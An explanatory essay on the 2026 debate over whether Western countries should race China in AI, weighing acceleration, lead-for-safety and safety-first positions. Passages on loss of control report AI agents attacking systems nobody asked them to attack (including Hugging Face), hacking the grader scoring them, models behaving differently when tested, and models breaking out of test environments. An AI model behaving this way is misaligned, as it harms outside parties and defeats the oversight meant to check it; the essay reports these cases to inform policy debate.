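# Should the West build AI faster than China? The case for speed and the case for safety first

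## The rivalry and the terms of the debate

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and people in Western governments, companies and universities disagree about whether their rivalry is a reason to build AI faster. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI soon agreed with him (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). President Donald Trump dismissed the idea the next day, saying that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

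### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. To make one, developers run a program over huge amounts of text, images and code and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it produces useful output. They then refine it by rewarding good answers and finished tasks. Training and running AI takes computing power, or compute, which depends on the number and quality of a developer's chips and on the electricity to run them. Besides chips and electricity, developers need data, algorithms and skilled people, and governments influence all five.

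Chips are the most contested input to AI. American firms design most of the leading chips, but factories in Taiwan make many of the most advanced ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that the dispute over the island's status already raises fears of war between America and China. The American government therefore subsidises factories at home and uses export controls, which are government limits on selling chips, chip-making tools or computing services to another country.

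Electricity supply for AI depends on permits as much as on fuel, because officials decide how quickly anyone may build power stations, transmission lines and data centres. Anthropic explained in a 2025 report that frontier training requires large amounts of energy at specific data centres, so surplus power elsewhere in the country is of little help. Raw materials matter too. China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earth elements as of 2023, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*, and these go into wind turbines and the magnets in data-centre cooling systems.

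The other inputs are harder to restrict. Copyright and privacy law govern what data a developer may collect, but a rival can also train its model on the outputs of someone else's. This process, called distillation, can cheaply pass on part of a model's ability. Algorithms spread through published papers, staff who change jobs, and models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. Spies can also steal algorithms, and some of the analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Visa rules and access to compute both affect where researchers work. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay published by Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang writes that higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to more compute draw many Chinese researchers to the United States.

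A country that is short of one input can still compete. Better algorithms, for example, get the same result from less compute, which can make up for a shortage of good chips. But they don't help much if there is no electricity to run the chips.

### Why energy, infrastructure and space come into it

The call for speed covers AI, energy, infrastructure and space. In AI it usually means fewer rules for developers and more money for research. That argument extends easily to building power stations, and *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* makes the connection clearly. Navin Girishankar and colleagues wrote it in early 2025 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They describe AI as a stack of models, data centres, chips and energy, and argue that "its binding constraint is physical infrastructure". They think whoever builds that infrastructure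 fastest and most reliably will win the race.

They estimate that the growth of data centres will require 40 to 90 gigawatts (GW) of new power by 2030. California, the most populous American state, uses about 27 GW on average (around 240 terawatt-hours a year), so even the low figure exceeds its needs. OpenAI, which stands to gain from quick permits and cheap power, helped to pay for the research. Its funding doesn't refute the estimate, but the estimate also assumes that demand for compute is nearly inexhaustible, which an AI company has every reason to want readers to believe.

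China's building programme gives the energy argument much of its force. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a floating platform 70 kilometres off the southern coast with two wind turbines as tall as a 73-storey building, and write of an "electron gap" between China and the US. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Energy will win the AI arms race* makes the popular version of the argument, that while Americans bicker, "China builds everything, everywhere, all at once". Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* is more careful, and starts from the premise that energy security and technological progress depend on each other. AI drives up electricity demand, and smarter grids bring security problems of their own.

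Space is less closely tied to AI than the other areas of rivalry. Satellites carry communications and military intelligence, both countries want to put astronauts on the Moon, and some companies hope to run data centres in orbit. Musk's company makes both rockets and AI models. But a power station helps AI developers in ways that a Moon landing mostly does not, so the case for speed in space needs its own evidence.

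### How the race idea took hold

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many in Washington read it as a challenge. The United States responded more forcefully in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Private firms had largely built the American lead in AI, and the government was now actively trying to preserve it.

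The goal then grew more ambitious. China's 2017 plan had been largely about building an industry. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The commission wanted a government programme aimed at this one capability, like the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, so that America would develop AGI first.

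In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weights model that came close to the best American models on reasoning tests, apparently at much lower cost, and American technology shares fell sharply. A few weeks later Vice President JD Vance promised in Paris that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. In July the administration published its AI Action Plan, along with executive orders to speed up permits for data centres, strengthen the grid and promote exports to allies.

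By 2026 Trump had come to treat the US lead over China as a reason not to regulate AI. In May he postponed an order on AI, saying he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Two months later, people in the AI industry, including the heads of leading companies, signed an open letter asking the government to help them slow down. They admitted that no company or country would do so alone. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini's response: "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?"

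Rendall and colleagues doubt that question's assumption that China is running the same race. They call this a "narrative" that has taken hold in the United States, and do not think China is yet determined to be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### What it would mean to win

The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" doesn't specify what there is to win. People use "AI race" to mean at least four different things, and a country could succeed at one while failing at the rest.

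People who talk about winning the AI race often mean having the best model. This is the easiest kind of lead to measure, since developers and outside testers publish scores, but a company holds it only until someone releases a better model, which may happen within weeks.

A country might instead win by having its AI used most widely, at home and abroad. Price, reliability and open weights can then matter more than the top score, because a firm in Jakarta or São Paulo may well choose a free model that is some months behind the frontier. The Action Plan's push for exports fits this meaning of winning. So does the "replacement doctrine" described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). Its holders expect AI to take over much human work and to speed up science and growth, but not to let one country overpower all the others.

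Military advantage depends on how armed forces use AI in cyber operations, intelligence and drones. A country with the best laboratories may have generals who are slow to use what they produce.

Another goal is to be the first to build AI that exceeds human ability. Amadori and colleagues describe the reasoning behind this goal as the dominance doctrine, which runs roughly as follows. AI does a growing share of the work of building better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Once AI does most of that work, human researchers no longer limit the pace of progress, and the leader pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. This gives it a decisive advantage, a technological lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals.

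Each step is a conjecture, and critics dispute several. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The doctrine also assumes that the winner can control the AI it has built.

Only in this last kind of race might a lead of a few months decide the outcome permanently. Many arguments are imprecise because they switch between these meanings of "race". Evidence that American models score higher than Chinese ones, or that China is adding power stations faster, is relevant to who will have the best model or the most compute next year, but it does not show that anyone is about to gain a decisive advantage. A person who thinks superintelligence is far off may still have good commercial or military reasons to want the United States ahead.

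### Misuse, loss of control and the security dilemma

The case against hurrying rests mostly on three dangers. The most familiar is misuse, where people use AI to do harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. The risk depends partly on the developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stresses developers' safeguards and how they test them. A company in a hurry has less time to build and test safeguards. But one company's caution doesn't stop people from misusing a rival's model that has weaker safeguards, or an open-weights model whose safeguards users can remove.

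Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct them. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Rendall and colleagues trace the problem to training. Developers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a capable system may find ways to collect the reward without doing the job. Even when a system behaves well, the developer cannot easily tell which goal it has learned, because many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Frontier models can also frequently detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, which makes testing less useful.

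In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that no one had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries about what a more capable swarm with similar faults would do. People disagree about how far to extrapolate from such cases. In a 2023 review of the evidence, the researcher Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large threat to human existence or that they pose none.

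The security dilemma is a much older idea from international relations. One state builds up its strength for defence. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and builds up in turn, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and both end up less safe. AI lends itself to this spiral. Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities are harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach quite different conclusions about who is ahead. Chips may be an example. The United States restricts sales to China to protect itself. China develops its own chips to depend less on the West, and CSIS then lists those chips among the reasons America must hurry.

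The dilemma applies only if both sides would be content with security. If China's leaders want dominance, American restraint would not reassure them and might give them an opening. Much therefore depends on what China is actually doing.

### Three positions

People who want to "out-accelerate China" favor rather different things. CSIS asks for federal money for nuclear power and chip factories. House Speaker Mike Johnson told interviewers in September that he wanted "some guardrails" as well as an American edge. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, write in *The Compute Coalition* about democracies as a group, which they believe have a narrow window to pull ahead.

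The family shares the acceleration position, which is that Western countries should put speed in AI, energy, infrastructure and space first in order to stay ahead of China. Others, including Amodei, would keep a lead over China and use part of it for pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Supporters of the safety-first position, including Rendall and colleagues, think that reducing AI risk should determine how fast AI is developed, if possible through an agreement with China that includes verification, so that each party can check that the others are complying.

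## The case for building faster than China

People who hold the acceleration position seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their speeches, plans and interviews, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will largely decide which countries have the most economic and military power.
2. China is close behind the United States and will keep going whatever the United States does.
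3. Whichever country leads will set the standards that others have to follow.
4. Rules at home slow down only the developers who obey them.
5. So building fast is itself a way to keep the country safe.

The Trump administration summarized much of this case in the opening of its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It wrote that America was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, and that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economically and militarily.

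### Would China keep going?

The claim that China will keep going regardless carries the most weight. Suppose that AI really will decide who has power, but that China would slow down if America did. The two countries could then slow down together, America would keep its lead, and the security case for hurrying would largely disappear. (People who want faster growth or new medicines would still have a case, but it would have little to do with China.)

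It is also the hardest claim to support. Anyone can compare Chinese and American models on public tests, but nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a serious American offer to slow down, because Washington has not made one. The early signs were discouraging. Chinese state media called Amodei's September proposal an American containment strategy (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). But state media's reaction to an essay by the head of a company is weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer from Washington.

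The argument also depends on the American lead being small, because a country that is years ahead can slow down somewhat and still stay ahead. Trump tends to describe the lead as comfortable. "We're the most sophisticated country in the world", he told reporters in Ireland (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). If he is right, there is less reason to reject a slowdown that would give up only part of the lead.

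Some rules do restrain only the developers who are subject to them. A law that made American developers wait six months before each release would not slow DeepSeek. But governments can also set rules for everything sold in their market, including Chinese models, as the EU does in its AI Act. China regulates its own developers too, and since 2023 they have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many chatbots to the public. Some rules cause very little delay. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which would hardly delay anyone by a month.

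### Who relies on which claim

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent bases his argument mainly on how much is at stake. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported his view in June. In September, days before Amodei's call, he went further and said that if China pulled away on AI "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

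Democrats have said much the same. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a January 2025 Axios report that President Biden's senior officials had been just as blunt in private about beating China. At a Senate hearing that May, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites both remarks and argues that this language has encouraged politicians to sacrifice regulation at home.

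High stakes are a reason for care as well as speed. If AI is so powerful that nothing else matters, losing control of it would be at least as bad as falling behind China.

House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN on 13 September that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". He preferred to let technology companies lead in making AI safer. According to Superville and Tang, he also wanted to gather the industry's leaders for "one big meeting" and saw no need to panic.

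Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, worries more about how short America's lead is. In August 2026 he published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay on how to spread the benefits of superintelligence widely. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes his warning that any policy that slows American model releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at significant risk. His reason, according to Open Magazine's *Zuckerberg Warns China Could Overtake US in AI Race, Urges Faster Buildout*, is that rivals copy and absorb each breakthrough within months, so even a small lead is valuable.

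That reasoning partly undercuts itself. If rivals copy everything within months, a one-month lead gained today will soon disappear too. An American company that delayed might lose sales, and perhaps some customers for good, but the delay would be unlikely to decide permanently who leads. A permanent lead would require advancing faster than rivals could copy, and Zuckerberg describes an industry in which rivals keep catching up.

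David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, cares most about standards. To him, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". *America Can Still Lose the AI Race*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise argues that efforts to undermine China will not be enough, and that unless America promotes and spreads its own technology, China will almost certainly build the foundations of a world that runs on AI.

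People favor different export controls depending on which of these claims they accept. Biden's officials came to fear that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently, so they tried to keep the best chips out of China. Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction".

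Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, used an argument like Sacks's to persuade Trump to let the company sell its H20 chips to China, according to Phenomenal World (2025). The administration later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that Washington has not been racing consistently. The goal of beating China has thus been used to justify both withholding chips from it and selling chips to it. The H200 sales also suggest that beating China was not the government's only priority.

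### Fewer rules and faster adoption

Vance outlined the programme in Paris in February 2025. He told the governments there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He advised them to be suspicious when big, established companies ask for safety rules, since the rules may protect those companies from competitors.

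Besides speeding up permits and power supply, the administration has cut federal rules, tried to limit state regulation of AI, and pushed its own departments to use AI. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In the Action Plan, the administration asked agencies to find and remove rules that hinder AI, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations opened under Biden.

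The plan does include some safety measures, such as research on how AI systems work and how to control them, tests of frontier models for national-security risks, and screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. But it puts no general duty on developers to make a frontier model safe before releasing it. Trump's June 2026 order took a similar approach and let companies decide whether the government should review their new models, as Garekar reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

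State laws have been harder to deal with. In 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous ones.

Supporters of these measures argue that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies and gives China a chance to pull ahead. The claim about slowing companies is reasonable, since a small company cannot easily follow fifty different sets of rules. One national law would be the obvious remedy, but Garekar found that as of mid-September 2026 Congress had not attempted a comprehensive one. If the administration won in court, developers would face few AI-specific rules.

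The administration also wants officials to use AI sooner. The Action Plan called for the government, especially the military, to buy AI faster. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered entry point to federal services, in September 2026.

### The military version

Defence contractors have made the military case for years. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that can "most rapidly and effectively integrate new technology into war-fighting wins". Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

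In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the department to act on this idea. His AI strategy aims to make the armed forces "AI-first". He told the department to be ready to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that can waive internal requirements that hold projects up. He wrote that the department must accept that the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If Hegseth meant it that way, he would rather deploy a system that falls somewhat short than wait for a better one.

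The military argument holds if armies that adopt AI quickly fight better than armies that don't, and if China's army is adopting it too. Neither condition requires superintelligence, or even having the best model.

Whether he is right about the risks depends on the task. For software that sorts supply orders, an imperfect system today is probably better than a perfect one in three years. That is much harder to say of systems that help choose targets, where a fault could kill the wrong people or start a fight that neither government wanted. Thirty days is also a short time to find out how a new model behaves when an enemy is trying to fool it.

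### Europe and Britain

European leaders also talk about a race, but they are behind and worry about depending on America as well as China. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, pointed out in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European. For Europeans, the claim that the leader in AI sets the standards is mostly a warning, because the leader is unlikely to be European.

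At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the AI race was far from over. She announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. The EU's smaller "AI factories" give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers.

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed postponing the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Separate duties for general-purpose models, the kind at issue in the race with China, had applied since August 2025, and the proposal left them largely unchanged. The delay would therefore mainly help companies that use AI, whereas the US government wants to ease regulation for the companies that build frontier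 models.

Britain is closer to the American approach. In January 2025 its government adopted an AI Opportunities Action Plan and promised to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and to create "AI growth zones" with quicker planning permission. A month later Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but the institute kept testing frontier models.

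According to Hsiao, when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, European governments answered that halting AI was not an option. But Amodei had asked for slower progress, not a halt, so a government could reject a halt and still support his proposal.

### How the position answers safety worries

Trump's main answer is that the danger is not real. On 14 September he phoned Huang live on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, called the fears "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. He also asked on social media when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. In another post, which Garekar reports, he wrote that the only safeguard the nation needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

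Other supporters of speed accept that the risks are real but think governments can add guardrails later. Even Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", and he argued that winning would itself help deal with the dangers. This position has some merit, because nobody knows exactly which rules future systems will need, and early rules may target the wrong problem. The country with the best models will also have more say over any rules the world adopts.

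Late action can work. In June 2026, for example, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. Garekar notes that the government had to use export-control law because there was no AI safety law to use. But the ban was practical only because Anthropic controls access to its models. No government can recall an open-weights model once people have downloaded it, and adding guardrails later doesn't help if the first serious failure is irreversible.

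Zuckerberg answers that defenders need the best models. In any free society, he writes, people can use tools for good or harm, and safety depends on defenders having more resources than attackers. He expects defenders to have more computing power, which will let them get more out of the same models, and sometimes to have better models too. He proposes that companies share new models with the government during training, so that engineers can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems early. He thinks this would not meaningfully delay the public's access.

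Using AI to defend against attacks works best in cybersecurity, where the same model that finds a flaw can often help fix it. But every hospital and water company that runs the faulty software has to install the fix, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because vaccines take time to test and manufacture, however much computing power their makers have. Zuckerberg concedes that there are few precedents for judging the biological risk, but notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so.

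His proposal is also a better argument for being ahead than for hurrying. Early access gives defenders a head start, which is longer if the company delays releasing the finished model to everyone else.

Sacks thinks companies can handle safety themselves. In a reply to Amodei and Altman on 13 September, he supported their decision to slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify it, but told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that their motives were not purely altruistic, since a company whose product enables a damaging cyberattack could face enormous liability. He also suspected "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to handicap newer rivals.

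Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it protects less against harms too large for any company to pay for. Sacks is also only partly right about permission. One company can slow down on its own, but it may then fall behind, and competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. This is why Amodei, who had a joint slowdown in mind, asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*.

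### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of six companies signed a short agreement on safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Despite its name, the Accord covers today's frontier models as well as any future AI that surpasses humans, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence".

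The signatories agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from getting into outside computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
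3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Banks have a similar structure, with risk controls, internal checkers, outside auditors and a board committee above them. But government supervisors can also demand a bank's records, fine it or shut it down. The Accord has no comparable supervisors and creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

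The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance argued for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

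The Accord goes further than leaving each company to decide on its own, because all six have publicly made the same promises and an outside auditor may find faults that a company's own staff have missed or played down. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments, so the clause on unintended access addresses a known problem. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and a signatory that skimps on its audits risks little more than embarrassment. Microsoft has not signed, though its chief executive had also signalled agreement with Amodei's call.

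The administration has taken a similar approach to China. On 16 September Bessent was open to discussing "shared risks" with Beijing (Curi and Caputo, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). In early October he criticised AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*, 2026). By November he was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods of testing models and tell each other about serious incidents, without committing to slow down (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). So even Bessent, who had said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, now sees some safety work as compatible with the race.

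### Who benefits from the argument

Critics object that the China argument is very good for technology companies' business. *When the chips are down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how these companies have used the race with China to ask for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. One of the co-authors set out much of this argument in the Transformer article.

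Technology executives and investors have cited competition with China when seeking public money or looser rules since at least 2017. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions to the government for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for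 training data.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between nations. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that the arms-race framing brings companies government support and lets them treat any call for accountability as a threat to the national interest. Amadori and colleagues quote a passage arguing that the race to AGI is in practice mainly between American companies.

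A claim can be true even when the person making it profits from it, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. The Transformer article itself acknowledges that some advocates of the race are true believers with legitimate concerns. Not all of them have something to sell, either. Biden's officials held the view strongly enough to restrict exports by some of America's most valuable companies.

Companies' commercial interests also differ. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and called export controls "misguided", while Anthropic, which has no chips to sell, supports them. In September 2026 the heads of three of the companies that compete most directly with Chinese developers asked for a slowdown, and Trump and Sacks then accused them of acting out of self-interest. The critics have ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to Anthropic.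 Nearly everyone in this debate has an interest in it, and that alone does not refute their arguments.

The objection is stronger against particular claims that rest on a company's word. Anyone can test Chinese models, so readers don't have to rely on Altman's or Zuckerberg's opinion of their quality. But American developers know the most about how much a given rule would slow them, and they also gain the most from exaggerating it. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) described Zuckerberg's essay as a vision of how the United States and Meta could both win. His claim that one month's delay could endanger American leadership needs support from someone who has no models to release.

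Describing AI development as a race may also do harm that the speakers do not intend. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant pointed to the plan's first line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

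## The case for keeping a lead and using part of it for safety

Some people accept most of the argument for staying ahead of China but don't think America should build AI as fast as it can. They want democracies to secure a clear lead, mainly by denying China chips and know-how, and to use part of that lead to make AI safe.

Amodei and his company, Anthropic, are the best-known supporters of this position. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also supports it, and published 23 recommendations on AI in August 2026. One aim of the recommendations, according to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, is to extend the American lead "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in negotiations. The institute also wants Washington to use its talks with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying an agreement.

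### A lead as a stock of time

Amodei gave an early version of the argument in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast. He said that critics of AI laws were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. He proposed using export controls to open up a gap. If America were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that on safety and still be eighteen months ahead. He admitted the plan might be futile.

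In this argument, a lead is time that developers can use for safety work. Suppose Chinese developers, at their normal speed, would need six months to get to where American developers are now. The Americans could then sacrifice up to six months of progress for safety work before China overtakes them. The less they slow down, the longer the lead lasts. At half speed, they lose half a month of lead every month, so the six-month lead lasts a year.

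China may slow down too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If the Americans work at a fraction *a* of their normal speed and the Chinese at a fraction *c*, a lead of *L* months lasts *L* / (*c* − *a*) months. The table applies this formula to a six-month lead. Its figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows how much China would slow down.

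| Speed of American developers | Lead lasts, if China keeps its normal speed | Lead lasts, if China slows to three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6 months | 8 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | 24 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 24 months | Indefinitely |

The leader can therefore sustain a moderate slowdown for much longer than a full stop, especially if China depends on copying. But this calculation is based on steady progress. A rival that reaches recursive self-improvement while the leader is holding back could close the gap much faster than the table shows.

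It also assumes there is a single lead to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities Amodei has in mind. A government that could not measure its lead precisely would be wise to stop using it for safety well before the lead ran out.

### From *Situational Awareness* to two scenarios for 2028

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case in June 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He argued that with a comfortable lead over China, America could spend extra months on alignment if it needed to, but with a very short lead it would feel pressure to carry on regardless. He also wanted much tighter security at AI companies to protect the lead from spies.

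Anthropic's early policy advice shared much with the acceleration position. In March 2025 the company urged the White House to restrict chip exports and build energy infrastructure quickly, which Semafor summed up as "build, baby, build". Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives the company's fullest account of why it wants democracies to lead.

One reason to keep a lead is the risk of repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and make arrests, and AI could do much of this work instead. Another reason is military. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, the Chinese government would have had it first.

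Anthropic also thinks a close race is bad for safety. With Chinese developers just behind them, American companies would feel pressure to release models with fewer checks, and governments would hesitate to regulate. Zuckerberg argues that the race is too close for even a month's delay, while Anthropic wants to widen the gap so that companies can delay without falling behind.

The paper contrasts two versions of 2028. In the first, America has tightened its controls and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI and more leverage over Beijing. In the second, America has left loopholes in its controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster, its military hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres running cheap Chinese models spread through poorer countries.

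To reach the first version, Anthropic asked for three things:

1. Stop China from getting chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and restrict its access to chip-making tools more tightly.
2. Punish and deter distillation of American models by Chinese companies.
3. Promote exports of American AI.

None of these would require an American developer to use any of the lead for safety. Anthropic explained how to extend the lead but not how much of it to use. It also didn't describe a 2028 in which America gets its long lead and then loses control of its own AI.

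### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

By September 2026 Amodei wanted to start using part of the lead for safety, and he gave two reasons. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had also alarmed him. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

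He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because, he wrote, models in 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and mount cyberattacks, so researchers now have plenty to study. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

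His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, from groups such as METR, the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits on how fast AI could advance without checks. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

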